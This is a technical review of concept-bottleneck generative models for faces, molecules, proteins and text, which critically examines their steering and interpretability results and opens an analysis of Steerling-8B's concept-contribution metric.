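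On one V100 graphics processor, this training took 14 hours for StyleGAN2 and 29.5 hours for a diffusion model, compared with 50 and 240 hours for the method of Ismail and colleagues. The concept controller, which has only an encoder, took 6 and 8.3 hours. These savings assume that the generator has already been trained.

The labelling model can be a classifier trained on labelled photographs, the image-and-text model CLIP given only the concept names, or a version of CLIP adjusted with 128 labelled images. Kulkarni and colleagues say the method needs little or no concept supervision, but their main results use the trained classifiers. For StyleGAN2 on faces, swapping scores worked 40% of the time with those classifiers and about 21% of the time with either version of CLIP.

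| Method | Faces, GAN | Birds, GAN | Faces, diffusion | Birds, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer trained with the generator | 25.6% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| Autoencoder, swapped scores | 47.1% | 19.9% | 23.1% | 25.8% |
| Autoencoder, optimised | 59.9% | 45.1% | 37.5% | 37.3% |
| Controller, optimised | 50.8% | 49.3% | 41.8% | 45.4% |

The "optimised" rows use the controller's steering algorithm, which adjusts the hidden representation until the concept reading changes. The second half of the generator then produces the image directly from the altered representation. The decoder is not used, so even the autoencoder's best steering results come from bypassing the concept layer.

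The comparison with Ismail and colleagues is less straightforward than it looks in the table. Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results from the released code, so they copied the numbers from the paper. Their own averages count turning concepts off as well as on, while the earlier test only turned them on. They report consistent improvements for every individual concept on which the earlier paper gives figures, but the swaps did not improve on the earlier results for every concept. With the GAN, swapping made 35% of faces male, compared with 54% for the earlier layer, and was slightly worse for wavy hair, but it was much better for smiles, cheekbones and open mouths.

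Their training also gives them an advantage under this kind of scoring. The autoencoder learns to make changes that one classifier recognises, and a second classifier, trained on the same set of concepts, then scores them. If both classifiers associate lipstick with feminine faces, the autoencoder can score higher by exploiting that association. The optimised changes could also score well by fooling the classifier, since the algorithm comes from research on adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly for that purpose.

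The human evaluation answers part of this concern. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw ten images at a time, steered and unsteered ones mixed, and clicked on those that showed the concept. In images steered by optimised changes through the autoencoder, the workers found a smile in 79% and the classifier in 77%. For "female", the figures were 41.5% and 43%. In the other comparisons the two differed by up to 11 points, in both directions. So the classifier isn't grossly wrong about smiles and gender, but these are the easy cases, and the workers weren't asked about harder ones such as attractiveness or cheekbones.

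Inserting the autoencoder into StyleGAN2 raised the Fréchet inception distance from 7.66 to 9.52. This reduced quality more than a layer trained with the generator did. With optimised changes, the distance stayed at about 7.7, as expected if the image doesn't pass through the autoencoder.

### The same methods on molecules

Molecules allow the same test without a fallible judge, because a program can determine from the structure whether a molecule contains a feature such as a four-membered ring. Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, tried both methods on a VAE that generates small organic molecules. They also counted how many other concepts stayed the same after one concept was changed, a measure of side effects that the face experiments lack.

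With the ten most balanced concepts, a concept layer trained with the generator turned on the requested substructure in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for a conventional conditional VAE. With 35 largely uncorrelated concepts, the layer did no better than the conventional model (14% against 15%), and the conventional model was better at turning substructures off (45% against 32%). In the ten-concept test, the layer also left only 55% of the other concepts unchanged, compared with 78% for the conventional model. The controller didn't consistently beat the conventional model either.

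Balaji and colleagues then steered towards the nearest combination of concepts that occurs in the training data, since changing a single concept can specify a molecule that can't exist. The concept layer now hit its target more often than the conventional model with every set of concepts, in some cases twice as often, but it still changed more of the other concepts. Some of these changes are unavoidable when substructures overlap. The underlying generator was also weak, since about a quarter of its molecules were chemically invalid even without a concept layer. The test is modest, but it suggests that the large advantages on faces are partly due to weak baselines or lenient scoring. Balaji and colleagues suspect leakage and plan to replace their simple concept encoder with concept embeddings. That may improve control, but *Measuring What Matters* gives little reason to expect less leakage.

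### Whether an altered generator is interpretable by design

Models with built-in explanations are usually trained as a whole, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues train only a small module inserted into a GAN. Their concept autoencoder still counts as interpretable by design, unlike the controller, because the altered GAN generates every image from the concept vector.

The explanation applies only to the altered generator, though. If a company inserted the autoencoder to explain its product but kept serving the unaltered generator, it would be explaining the product with an imitation, which has the weakness Rudin described. Even in the altered diffusion model, the explanation is partial. Kulkarni and colleagues use the autoencoder only in the last 40% of the noise schedule, because earlier images are too noisy for it to extract concepts from. The original network runs alone before that, so the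 autoencoder doesn't explain what those earlier steps determine about the image.

### From steering to explaining

Both designs use the named part for at least some concepts, which satisfies the first of the four questions. The second question is whether changing that part has the predicted effect, and this depends heavily on the concept and the generator. The StyleGAN2 for birds that Kulkarni and colleagues altered is the clearest warning. Its concept readings agreed with a classifier 81% of the time, but swapping the scores produced the requested feature in only 10.5% of cases. A user would see mostly correct labels that had little control over the picture.

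Successful steering doesn't show what determines an unaltered image either. Information about the mouth could be stored in both the smiling scores and the unlabelled numbers, with the decoder following the scores whenever the two disagree. Every swap would then work, since training rewards that behaviour, but both sources would shape the mouth in ordinary images. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that their swaps discourage such duplicates, because the unlabelled numbers stay fixed during a swap and would conflict with the new scores. This trains the decoder to ignore a duplicate when there is a conflict, but it doesn't remove the duplicate. A test for duplicates would keep the smiling scores and replace the unlabelled numbers with those of another face. If the smile changed, the scores were not its only source. Neither group reports this test.

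The labels are also less tight than they look, which bears on the third question. In the autoencoder, the probability of a smile depends only on the difference between its two scores:

$$p(\text{smiling}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c^+ - c^-)}}$$

Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 7 and 5, because only the difference between the two scores matters. The concept loss therefore does not constrain their sum, and swapping the scores leaves the sum unchanged. The sum can thus store one number about anything for each labelled pair, and the reconstruction losses encourage the encoder to store as much of the face as it can. Nobody has shown that the encoder uses the sum this way, but nothing in the concept loss prevents it.

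How much of the image comes from the unlabelled channel has not been measured for either design. The count of unlabelled numbers is a poor guide, since a single one could control the whole background. Removing the channel from the GAN of Ismail and colleagues ruined the images and cut steering success from 25.6% to 16.5%. If the channel had only let the model bypass the concepts, removing it should have improved steering. The labelled embeddings may have had to take over the missing detail, or the classifiers may have been inaccurate on the damaged faces.

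Kulkarni and colleagues examined the unlabelled channel by generating 5,000 faces and picking the ten that activated each unlabelled number most strongly. They found one number for sunglasses and another for earrings. This helps extend the list of concepts, but ten extreme images reveal little about what a number does in the other 4,990. A better measure would keep the labelled part fixed, draw the unlabelled part at random and record how much of the picture changes, then do the reverse.

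*A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models* (Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor steering in existing generators to leakage. It replaces soft concept values with hard ones and reports consistently better steering. *CoCo-Bot* removes the unlabelled channel, arguing that it compromises interpretability, and steers only through explicit concepts. If a short list of concepts has to specify a whole face, soft concept values are a likely place for the model to encode the detail that the list leaves out.

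## Protein language models with measurable concepts

Some protein concepts can be measured directly, whereas a classifier or a person has to judge whether a generated face smiles, and either can be wrong. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model learns from millions of natural proteins to fill in hidden letters or to continue a string, and it can then generate new proteins. The review *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (2025) gives ESM as an example of a model that fills in hidden letters and ProtGPT2 as an example of one that continues a string.

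Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues added a concept layer to a model that fills in hidden letters in protein sequences, in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design* (2025, first posted in 2024). Ismail and Adebayo had already worked on the image generators with a concept layer, and both later worked on Steerling-8B.

### The concept module and the linear decoder

An encoder reads a protein with some letters hidden, and the concept module estimates a value for each named concept. As in the image generators, an unlabelled part carries whatever the named concepts leave out. The main difference is what comes after the concepts. In an image generator it is a deep network, but here it is a linear decoder, which only multiplies and adds. In simplified form, the logit of amino acid $a$ at a hidden position is

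$$\ell_a = \sum_i c_i\, w_{i,a} + u_a$$

where $c_i$ is the value of concept $i$, $w_{i,a}$ is a learned weight linking that concept to that amino acid, and $u_a$ is the contribution of the unlabelled part.

A user can therefore calculate the direct effect of an intervention in advance. Suppose the "hydrophobicity" unit has a weight of 2 for leucine, which repels water, and -1 for lysine, which attracts it. Lowering the unit's value by 1 reduces leucine's logit by 2 and raises lysine's by 1. This multiplies the odds of lysine against leucine by $e^3$, or about 20.

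The decoder is readable, but the encoder's weights don't show how it arrived at the concept values or at $u_a$. The model also relies heavily on the unlabelled part. Average hydrophobicity has one value for the whole protein, so in this formula it can make leucine less likely in general but can't determine which leucine to replace.

The models come in four sizes, from 24 million to 3 billion parameters. Prescient Design, a research group at the drug company Genentech, offers all four for download through its software library *LBSTER*. Each model has 718 concepts and was trained on UniRef50, a large and mostly unannotated collection of proteins, and Swiss-Prot, a collection that biologists have annotated by hand.

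Some of the 718 concepts are physical or chemical properties that software can compute from the amino acid sequence alone. The rest are annotations, such as a protein's biological role, established by experiment or inferred from related proteins. Standard software computes a few dozen sequence properties at most, so the large majority of the concepts must be annotations.

### Checking a concept by formula

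The usual measure of average hydrophobicity is the GRAVY score (short for "grand average of hydropathy"). Each amino acid has a fixed value between -4.5 for arginine, which attracts water most, and 4.5 for isoleucine, which repels it most. The score is the mean over the $n$ letters of the sequence:

$$\text{GRAVY}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k(x_j)$$

where $k(x_j)$ is the value of the letter at position $j$. The documentation of LBSTER suggests, as an example request, making the sequence MKTVRQERLKSIVRIL less hydrophobic. Its score takes a minute to work out by hand.

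| Amino acid | Count | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (methionine) | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| K (lysine) | 2 | -3.9 | -7.8 |
| T (threonine) | 1 | -0.7 | -0.7 |
| V (valine) | 2 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| R (arginine) | 3 | -4.5 | -13.5 |
| Q (glutamine) | 1 | -3.5 | -3.5 |
| E (glutamate) | 1 | -3.5 | -3.5 |
| L (leucine) | 2 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| S (serine) | 1 | -0.8 | -0.8 |
| I (isoleucine) | 2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

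The totals add up to -2.9, and dividing by 16 gives a score of -0.18. If a steered model replaces the first isoleucine with threonine and the last leucine with serine, the sum falls to -12.7 and the score to -0.79. Anyone with the table of values can confirm without a classifier that the steering worked.

Side effects are just as easy to measure, because a researcher can recompute properties such as net charge after every intervention. Near neutral pH, each lysine or arginine adds about one positive charge and each glutamate removes one, so the original sequence has a net charge of about +4. The two replacements leave the charge unchanged. If the model had put lysine in both places, the score would have dropped further, to -1.19, but the charge would have risen to +6.

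Some computed properties have names that imply more than their formulas measure. The "instability index" adds up fixed values for neighbouring pairs of amino acids. Its inventors derived these values by comparing proteins known to be stable with others known to be unstable. Software can compute the index exactly, but the result is only a prediction of whether a new protein is unstable.

### What the steering comparison shows

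Ismail and colleagues report that interventions on their protein model changed the chosen concept three times as much as the baselines, which included conditional models. For the computed concepts, this is better evidence than the success rates for faces, because the scoring can't favour one model's style of change.

The figure is still a ratio, though, and a weak baseline may have inflated it, as with the image generators. A larger change is also not always better. A chemist who wants a GRAVY score of -0.5 isn't helped by a model that overshoots to -1.2. The largest possible reduction is easy to reach, since a chain made only of arginine scores -4.5, but that chain is useless as a protein. The size of the change therefore means little without some measure of whether the result still looks like a protein.

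Ismail and colleagues found that the model with the concept layer performed comparably to ordinary protein language models, both on other prediction tasks and in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts hidden letters. These results are for the model without steering. To assess a steered sequence, researchers often use "naturalness", which is roughly how probable a language model finds each letter given the rest. LBSTER's naturalness score can catch the arginine chain, but it again relies on a model to assess the sequence. *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering*, a review, warns that even the best protein language models often give high confidence to sequences that don't fold in the laboratory.

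The paper's therapeutic example is siltuximab, an approved antibody that blocks the signalling protein interleukin-6. The aim was to make it less hydrophobic, which matters because hydrophobic antibodies tend to clump together. The formula can show that a proposed version has a lower hydrophobicity score, but not that it still binds interleukin-6 or that it clumps less, since clumping depends on which hydrophobic parts lie on the surface.

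### Finding errors in the decoder weights

Because the decoder is linear, a developer can also check its weights for faults before generating any protein, which Ismail and colleagues present as one of the three main benefits of the design. With a computed concept, the developer knows roughly what the weights should be. Aromaticity, for instance, is the share of phenylalanine, tryptophan and tyrosine in the sequence, so the aromaticity unit should give those three higher weights than the other 17 amino acids. If its weight for tryptophan is among the lowest, the model has probably learned the concept wrongly, and raising aromaticity will tend to remove tryptophan. Similarly, the weights of the hydrophobicity unit should roughly follow the table of values used to calculate the GRAVY score.

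This is more direct than looking for faults in generated pictures, but a concept's weights are meaningful only relative to one another. Adding the same number to all 20 weights changes every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the sign of a single weight has no meaning.

Related concepts cause a worse problem, because very different weights can give almost the same predictions. Suppose a model has two units for charge at slightly different levels of acidity, and their values are nearly always equal. Weights of 1 and 1 for lysine then give almost the same predictions as weights of 5 and -3. The negative weight looks like an error, although the model predicts hidden letters equally well. The negative weight does matter for steering, because raising the second unit alone would remove lysine. So an odd weight is a good reason to test an intervention, but it doesn't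 prove that the model's predictions are wrong.

### Concepts without a formula

A newly generated protein has no entry in Swiss-Prot. If a user turns on an annotation such as "zinc finger" (a small fold that holds a zinc atom, often found in proteins that bind DNA), researchers can't establish whether the result has one by calculating from its letters alone. They have to use a predictor or compare it with known proteins, so they have much the same problem as with faces.

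*ProtSAE* (2025) steers a protein language model with a sparse autoencoder trained to match biological annotations. Its developers hid half of the amino acids in proteins related to a concept, had the model fill them in with and without steering, and compared the resulting structures with those of natural proteins that have the concept. For "DNA-binding transcription repressor activity", one steered protein scored 0.83 on a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical. That is a close match, but half of the amino acids came from a related protein, and a similar shape doesn't show that the protein represses transcription.

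*Steering Protein Language Models* (2025) aims to make proteins that resemble lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacterial cell walls, more heat-resistant and soluble. The paper uses predictors to choose 100 example proteins with the desired property and 100 without, then steers along the difference between the two groups. Any systematic error in the predictor therefore biases the steering.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tried to make ESM-2, an ordinary protein language model, produce four kinds of structure by fixing one sparse autoencoder feature for each. They predicted how each generated protein would fold and searched the result for the requested structure. Only the helix, a simple coil, improved consistently. The apparent gain for the "coiled coil", in which several helices wind around each other, came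 from single helices that the detection program had counted as coiled coils. The feature for zinc fingers was the best detector of the four, scoring 0.907 out of 1 at recognising them in natural proteins, but fixing it never produced one. The bird generator of Kulkarni and colleagues had the same weakness. A concept bottleneck might do better because its developers train the units for this purpose, but the threefold improvement on computed properties is no evidence that it does better on annotations.

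### From a computed property to a working protein

The GRAVY score doesn't depend on the order of the letters. The example sequence reversed, LIRVISKLREQRVTKM, still scores -0.18, although a reversed protein generally doesn't fold into the same shape. Since a protein's function depends largely on its shape, a model could meet every hydrophobicity target and still produce a protein that has lost its function.

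Hinjos and Urcelay observed something similar. Besides the structural features, they steered the hydrophobicity, charge and instability index of ESM-2's output, all calculated by formula. They tried to raise each property in 40 proteins that scored low on it and lower it in 40 that scored high, at seven strengths. Plain steering barely separated the two groups except at the greatest strength. When they added a second network that pulls the model's altered internal state back towards states that occur naturally, the calculated values of all three properties moved clearly in the intended directions.

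Hinjos and Urcelay also used a structure predictor to estimate how well each protein would fold. Every protein ended up with about the same mediocre score, regardless of its starting point or whether the second network was used. They attribute this to the amount of rewriting, since their procedure replaced a tenth of the letters in each of 30 rounds. Changing only a few letters of an antibody carries less risk, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the siltuximab example. It does show that steering can produce a large, correctly measured change in a property and also make the protein worse. They note that earlier steering studies had reported the properties without checking the folding.

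Their controls would be useful for any model of this type. The correcting network shifted the properties even at a steering strength of zero, so they subtracted that shift when reporting each direction separately. They also report the difference between steering up and steering down, which cancels any artefact that shifts all proteins the same way. That difference wouldn't cancel a pull towards the average, because such a pull raises low-scoring proteins and lowers high-scoring ones, so the zero-strength comparison is still needed.

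Ismail and colleagues chose proteins partly because real-world experiments can test what the model does. However, there appears to be no published laboratory test of a protein designed with their model, so the evidence that its designs work is entirely computational. Much of the related work has the same limitation. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that steering increased an enzyme's activity, but this activity was predicted by another model, not measured in a laboratory.

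Work on other design systems shows that such tests are feasible. *Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields* (2025) selected 190 of 10,000 redesigned antibody loops and measured how strongly they bind. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) used a system called Prompteina to design proteins that bind to GM2A, a human protein involved in a rare inherited disease. An outside company could test 89 of the 90 selected designs and classified nine as binders, six of them reasonably strong. This is a respectable result for a target on which an earlier attempt with 30 designs had failed, but about nine in ten of the selected designs did not bind. The test also measured only binding, not whether a protein would work as a treatment.

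Researchers have also applied the concept layer to other biological data. Madsen and colleagues group the protein model with a 2026 model by Andersson and others, which generates hypothetical states of single cells. They note that all these earlier models are much smaller than Steerling-8B and have far fewer concepts. Text models lack the protein model's advantage of measurable concepts, because no table of fixed values can determine whether a paragraph is about investing.

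## Language models fine-tuned to use a concept layer

Adding a concept layer to a language model requires concept labels for thousands of texts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned existing language models (trained them further on new data) so that named units feed into the output. They built one version that classifies texts and another that generates them.

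### Concept labels from a similarity score

The classifier sorts film and Yelp reviews into positive and negative, news into four topics, and encyclopedia entries into 14 kinds, such as companies or plants. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for features typical of each class and got between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset, such as "overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews.

To label the texts, they used a sentence embedding model $E$, a network that turns texts into lists of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. The score of concept $c_i$ for a text $x$ is

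$$S_i(x) = E(c_i) \cdot E(x)$$

Scoring 560,000 encyclopedia entries took about 1.7 hours. Asking a language model about every entry-concept pair would have taken 267 million queries. But the score measures whether a text is related to a concept, not whether the concept applies to it. A review containing the words "not overpriced at all" may well score high on "overpriced".

The researchers therefore correct the scores before training. They keep a score only if it is positive and ChatGPT listed the concept for the text's class, and set all others to zero. This removes the "overpriced" score from a positive review that says "not overpriced at all", because ChatGPT listed "overpriced" for negative reviews. But the correction also creates new errors. If a customer praises the lobster but gives a bad rating because of the price, the score for "amazing flavors" becomes zero, so the unit learns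 something closer to "praised flavors in a favorable review".

| Dataset | Concepts | Uncorrected | Corrected | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News (AGnews) | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia (DBpedia) | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

These accuracies are for models built on RoBERTa, a small language model. With the correction, the concept model roughly matches an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. When Sun and colleagues started from GPT-2, the concept model trailed the ordinary one by 1.9 points on news.

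They attribute the gain to better concept scores, but the correction also adds class information to the concept labels. Any positive score for a concept on the "positive review" list reveals that the review is positive. The network below the concept layer can learn to recognise the class, as an ordinary classifier would, and then activate that class's concepts. High accuracy is weak evidence against this. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that even bottlenecks trained on random words do much better than chance, and acknowledges that the step from input to concepts remains a black box.

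The final layer is easy to read. It computes the score of class $k$ from the unit values $a_j$, which can't be negative:

$$\ell_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, a_j + b_k$$

Concept $j$ contributes exactly $W_{kj}a_j$ to class $k$. During training, a penalty that grows with the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, so fewer concepts affect each class. In the GPT-2 version with corrected labels, the penalty lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points.

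Some of the resulting explanations are odd. Sun and colleagues list the five largest concept contributions for three randomly chosen texts per dataset. For a complaint about a $32 haircut, the list includes "excessive fees" but also "no valet service". Of the two positive Yelp reviews, one is about a restaurant near a cinema and the other is about a Cirque du Soleil show. Both lists include "quick and easy setup" and "engaging podcasts", though neither review mentions a podcast. Two examples are weak evidence, but we would expect such results if these units partly respond to any favorable review.

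Sun and colleagues also removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews described something as overpriced. This suggests that the unit affects predictions mostly on relevant reviews, although the comparison lacks the same figure for negative reviews in general. The classifier had been right about 98% of the 38,000 test reviews, so most of the 2,726 must really have been negative, and the edited classifier gets them wrong, though Sun and colleagues present such removals as a way to make predictions fairer.

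### What the human raters could see

Sun and colleagues used paid workers on Mechanical Turk to test what they call faithfulness. In the first task, workers saw a concept's name and the five texts that activated its unit most strongly, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched the concept. The concept model averaged 4.12, against 2.75 for a comparison model. The advantage was large on three datasets, but on film reviews both models scored 3.47.

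In the second task, workers saw a text, the predicted class and two lists of five concepts, one from each model, and chose the better explanation. About half preferred the concept model's list, 29% preferred the other model's, and 14% found them equally good. The published shares add up to only 92%. Three workers answered each question.

The paper is inconsistent about the comparison model. The main text describes a reimplementation of two earlier concept classifiers, with labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, whereas the appendix describes randomly chosen texts and concepts. The appendix may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), which reported ratings 1.39 times those of a random baseline. The later paper reports a ratio of 1.5.

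The first task does test the model, since it checks whether a unit's name fits the texts that activate it most, which people have to judge. However, the appendix describes testing only the five most strongly activated concepts per dataset, or 20 of 1,148, and using only the top texts for each.

The second task could measure only plausibility, because workers saw nothing of the computation. A system that ignored its concepts and printed five sensible reasons would have done well. The task may also favor unfaithful explanations. If the Cirque du Soleil prediction did depend on the "engaging podcasts" unit, replacing that item with "talented acrobats" would make the list more convincing but less accurate. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) found that many visually compelling concept explanations for images were unfaithful.

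### Why the generator needs an adversary

For text generation, Sun and colleagues started from Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They feed its hidden state into two parallel layers, one with a unit for each concept and one without labels. As in the protein model, a linear layer combines both into the logit of each token $y$:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i c_i\, w_{i,y} + \sum_j u_j\, v_{j,y}$$

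Here $c_i$ are the concept values, $u_j$ are the unlabelled values, and $w$ and $v$ are learned weights. The concept loss trains the concept units to identify the topic of the text, and the token loss trains the model to predict the next token.

Neither loss requires the model to use the concept units when generating text, so these units can detect a topic perfectly and still barely influence the output. The unlabelled layer reads the same hidden state, so it can also encode that a text is about business, and the token loss is equally low whichever layer supplies that information. Training also penalises large weights $w$ but not large $v$, which favours using the unlabelled layer.

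Suppose the model is in the middle of a business story, and the unlabelled layer contributes 5 to the logit of "shares" and 1 to the logit of "goal". The sports unit has a weight of 0.01 for "goal" and 0 for "shares". If a user sets this unit to 100, the logit of "goal" rises only from 1 to 2, so "shares" is still about 20 times as likely. The model writes "shares", which becomes part of the context, and the unlabelled layer favours business words again at the next step.

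If the unlabelled layer couldn't distinguish the topics, it might contribute 3 to the scores of both "goal" and "shares". Predicting well would then depend on the concept units, so the model would learn larger weights for them. With a weight of 0.05, setting the sports unit to 100 raises the score for "goal" to 8 while "shares" stays at 3, which makes "goal" about 150 times as likely as "shares".

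To produce this situation, Sun and colleagues train an adversary, a small linear classifier that tries to identify the concept from the unlabelled values. At the same time, they train the unlabelled layer to make the adversary's answer as uncertain as possible, by minimising

$$L_e = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the adversary gives to concept $i$. With four topics, $L_e$ is 0 if the adversary is certain and falls to about -1.39 if it gives each topic 25%. After training, the researchers discard the adversary.

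### Detection, steering and fluency

To test steering, Sun and colleagues gave the model no prompt, set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, and generated 100-token texts. They then used a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier to check whether each text belonged to the chosen class. Perplexity here measures how poorly the original Llama3-8B predicts the generated text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

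| | Film reviews | Yelp | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Concept detected | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Steering works | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering works, no adversary | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity | 116 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, no adversary | 59 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model | 85 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

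Without the adversary, detection is equally good, as the argument above predicts, because the concept loss alone trains it. Steering is much worse. Sun and colleagues call it close to random generation, but chance would be 50%, 50%, 25% and 7% if the classes were equally common. The concept units therefore had some influence even without the adversary, especially on news.

The steering results with the adversary are strong, and they remain reasonably strong in other models. A version built on Llama2-13B scored between 86% and 93%, and one built on Mistral-7B scored between 62% and 85%. However, the paper does not compare these results with another steering method. Its table lists "No" for the ordinary model's steerability, although one could fine-tune that model on texts that begin with their topic and then steer it by typing the topic.

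On Yelp, the concept model's perplexity is twice that of the ordinary model. The Llama2-13B version's perplexity is higher than its ordinary counterpart's on all four datasets, by factors of 1.3 to 2.5. Given these differences, Sun and colleagues' conclusion that quality does not suffer seems too generous. They argue that small differences in perplexity don't matter because disfluent text can reach about 500.

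### Whether the unlabelled layer forgets

Information can remain in a model's representations even when an adversary fails to recover it during training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers while also training an adversary to recover the writers' demographic attributes. The adversary ended at chance level, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations recovered the attributes substantially better than chance, because the network had learned to defeat only the original adversary. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found the same with models that predict age. Its new classifier was a plain logistic regression, so even a simple linear model could recover the information.

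By contrast, *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) proves that its version of the method leaks nothing under certain conditions, and reports better protection than earlier methods on eight datasets. Those conditions are hard to meet in a generator. A generator has to represent baseball to predict the word "inning", and a single sports unit can't distinguish baseball from tennis. If the unlabelled layer contains that detail, it also contains the topic. Removing the topic completely from that layer would therefore make the model worse at predicting words.

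Sun and colleagues don't report training a new classifier on their unlabelled layer. The steering scores show that the concept units gained much influence, but the unlabelled layer may still shape the topic of unsteered text.

### The toxicity demonstration

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned a chatbot with four concept units. Two detect whether a user's query is harmless or harmful, and the other two make the reply benign or toxic. The chatbot identified harmful queries with 99.96% accuracy on the test set, and its replies matched the setting of the reply units 91% of the time.

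Such high accuracy suggests that the test queries were easy to tell apart, and no test included users who disguise a harmful request. Roughly one reply in twelve did not match the setting, which is a lot for a safety control. Anyone who can set the units can also use them to request toxic replies. The experiment shows convincingly that users can read and set the units, but the control is not yet a safeguard.

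### How few concepts there are

The generator's concepts are the class labels of its training data, so each model has between 2 and 14 of them and covers one kind of text. For a generated Yelp review about lobster, the named part of the explanation can contain little more than "positive" or "negative". Madsen and colleagues pretrained Steerling-8B with tens of thousands of concepts. Sun and colleagues mention that their scoring method could supply more concepts for generation, but they report no generator trained that way. Because the last layer is linear, Sun and colleagues could have calculated how much of each logit comes from the concept units, but they don't report that share.

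### Later concept layers

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, insert a layer with no unlabelled channel into a finished model. Each concept gets a direction, computed by running its name or description through the first part of the model. With these directions as the rows of a matrix $M$, the layer replaces the hidden state $h$ by

$$h' = M^{+} M h$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which turns concept values back into a hidden state. They then retrain the later layers to cope with the lost information. The test model was a small sentence encoder with 384 numbers in its hidden state, and they used 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories. Classification accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original on three datasets. They did not test text generation.

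Those accuracies can't show whether the concept names are correct. $M^{+}M$ keeps only the part of $h$ that can be written as a combination of the concept directions, so any other set of directions with the same combinations gives the same result. For instance, a layer with directions for "sport" and "money" passes on the same hidden state as one that uses their sum and difference. The names affect the output only when someone changes a concept value.

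Other successors add labels to sparse autoencoders. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves one unit for each concept, such as the relation "birth city", and uses the rest to preserve other information. The language model stays frozen, so the method is closer to a post-hoc tool than to a model trained to be readable. *TaxoSAE* (2026) arranges the concepts in a taxonomy, so that a user can read and correct both a specific concept and the broader categories above it.

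*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes the less useful units from an autoencoder and adds labelled ones. In LLaVA, a model that generates text about images, the labelled units were more interpretable than the ordinary units but steered less well than the ordinary units that remained.

Newer work also tests steering more strictly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reduces toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B, varies the strength of every method, and compares the methods at settings where their text stays equally close to the prompt's topic. This prevents a method from scoring better just because it steers more strongly, which remains possible when testing only at a strength setting of 100. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on 500 concepts but applies its most resource-intensive measures to only 50.

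## What the evidence for Steerling-8B shows

Steerling-8B splits the hidden state $h$ at each position into a labelled part $\hat{k}$, an unlabelled part $\hat{u}$ and a residual $\varepsilon$. Each labelled concept has a direction, a learned list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and the labelled part is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its concept is. Madsen and colleagues claim that this split lets users trace an output to named concepts. They also claim that users can trace it to words in the prompt and to training data, and can steer the model by concept, and that the concept layer works better in larger models. All the published measurements appear to come from the developers, so it matters what each one could have shown.

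### A sum that is exact for any set of concepts

The residual is whatever the other two parts leave over:

$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon = h$$

So the output layer receives the original hidden state "identically", as Madsen and colleagues note, which makes the split of each logit exact. But the split would be just as exact for any $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, including meaningless ones, because the residual makes up the difference.

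Suppose a hidden state of two numbers gives a token a logit of 5.0, and the token's output weights are (1, 2). The labelled part of the hidden state is (0.8, 0), which contributes 0.8 to the logit. The unlabelled part contributes 1.0 and the residual contributes the remaining 3.2. Now suppose the labelled concept points in an arbitrary new direction, so that the labelled part becomes (0, 0.8).

| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
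|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original direction | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| Arbitrary direction | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.52 |

The model's output hasn't changed, but the labelled concept now seems twice as important. The last column is a metric that Madsen and colleagues use to measure how much of a prediction goes through the concept layer:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|L| + |U|}{|L| + |U| + |R|}$$

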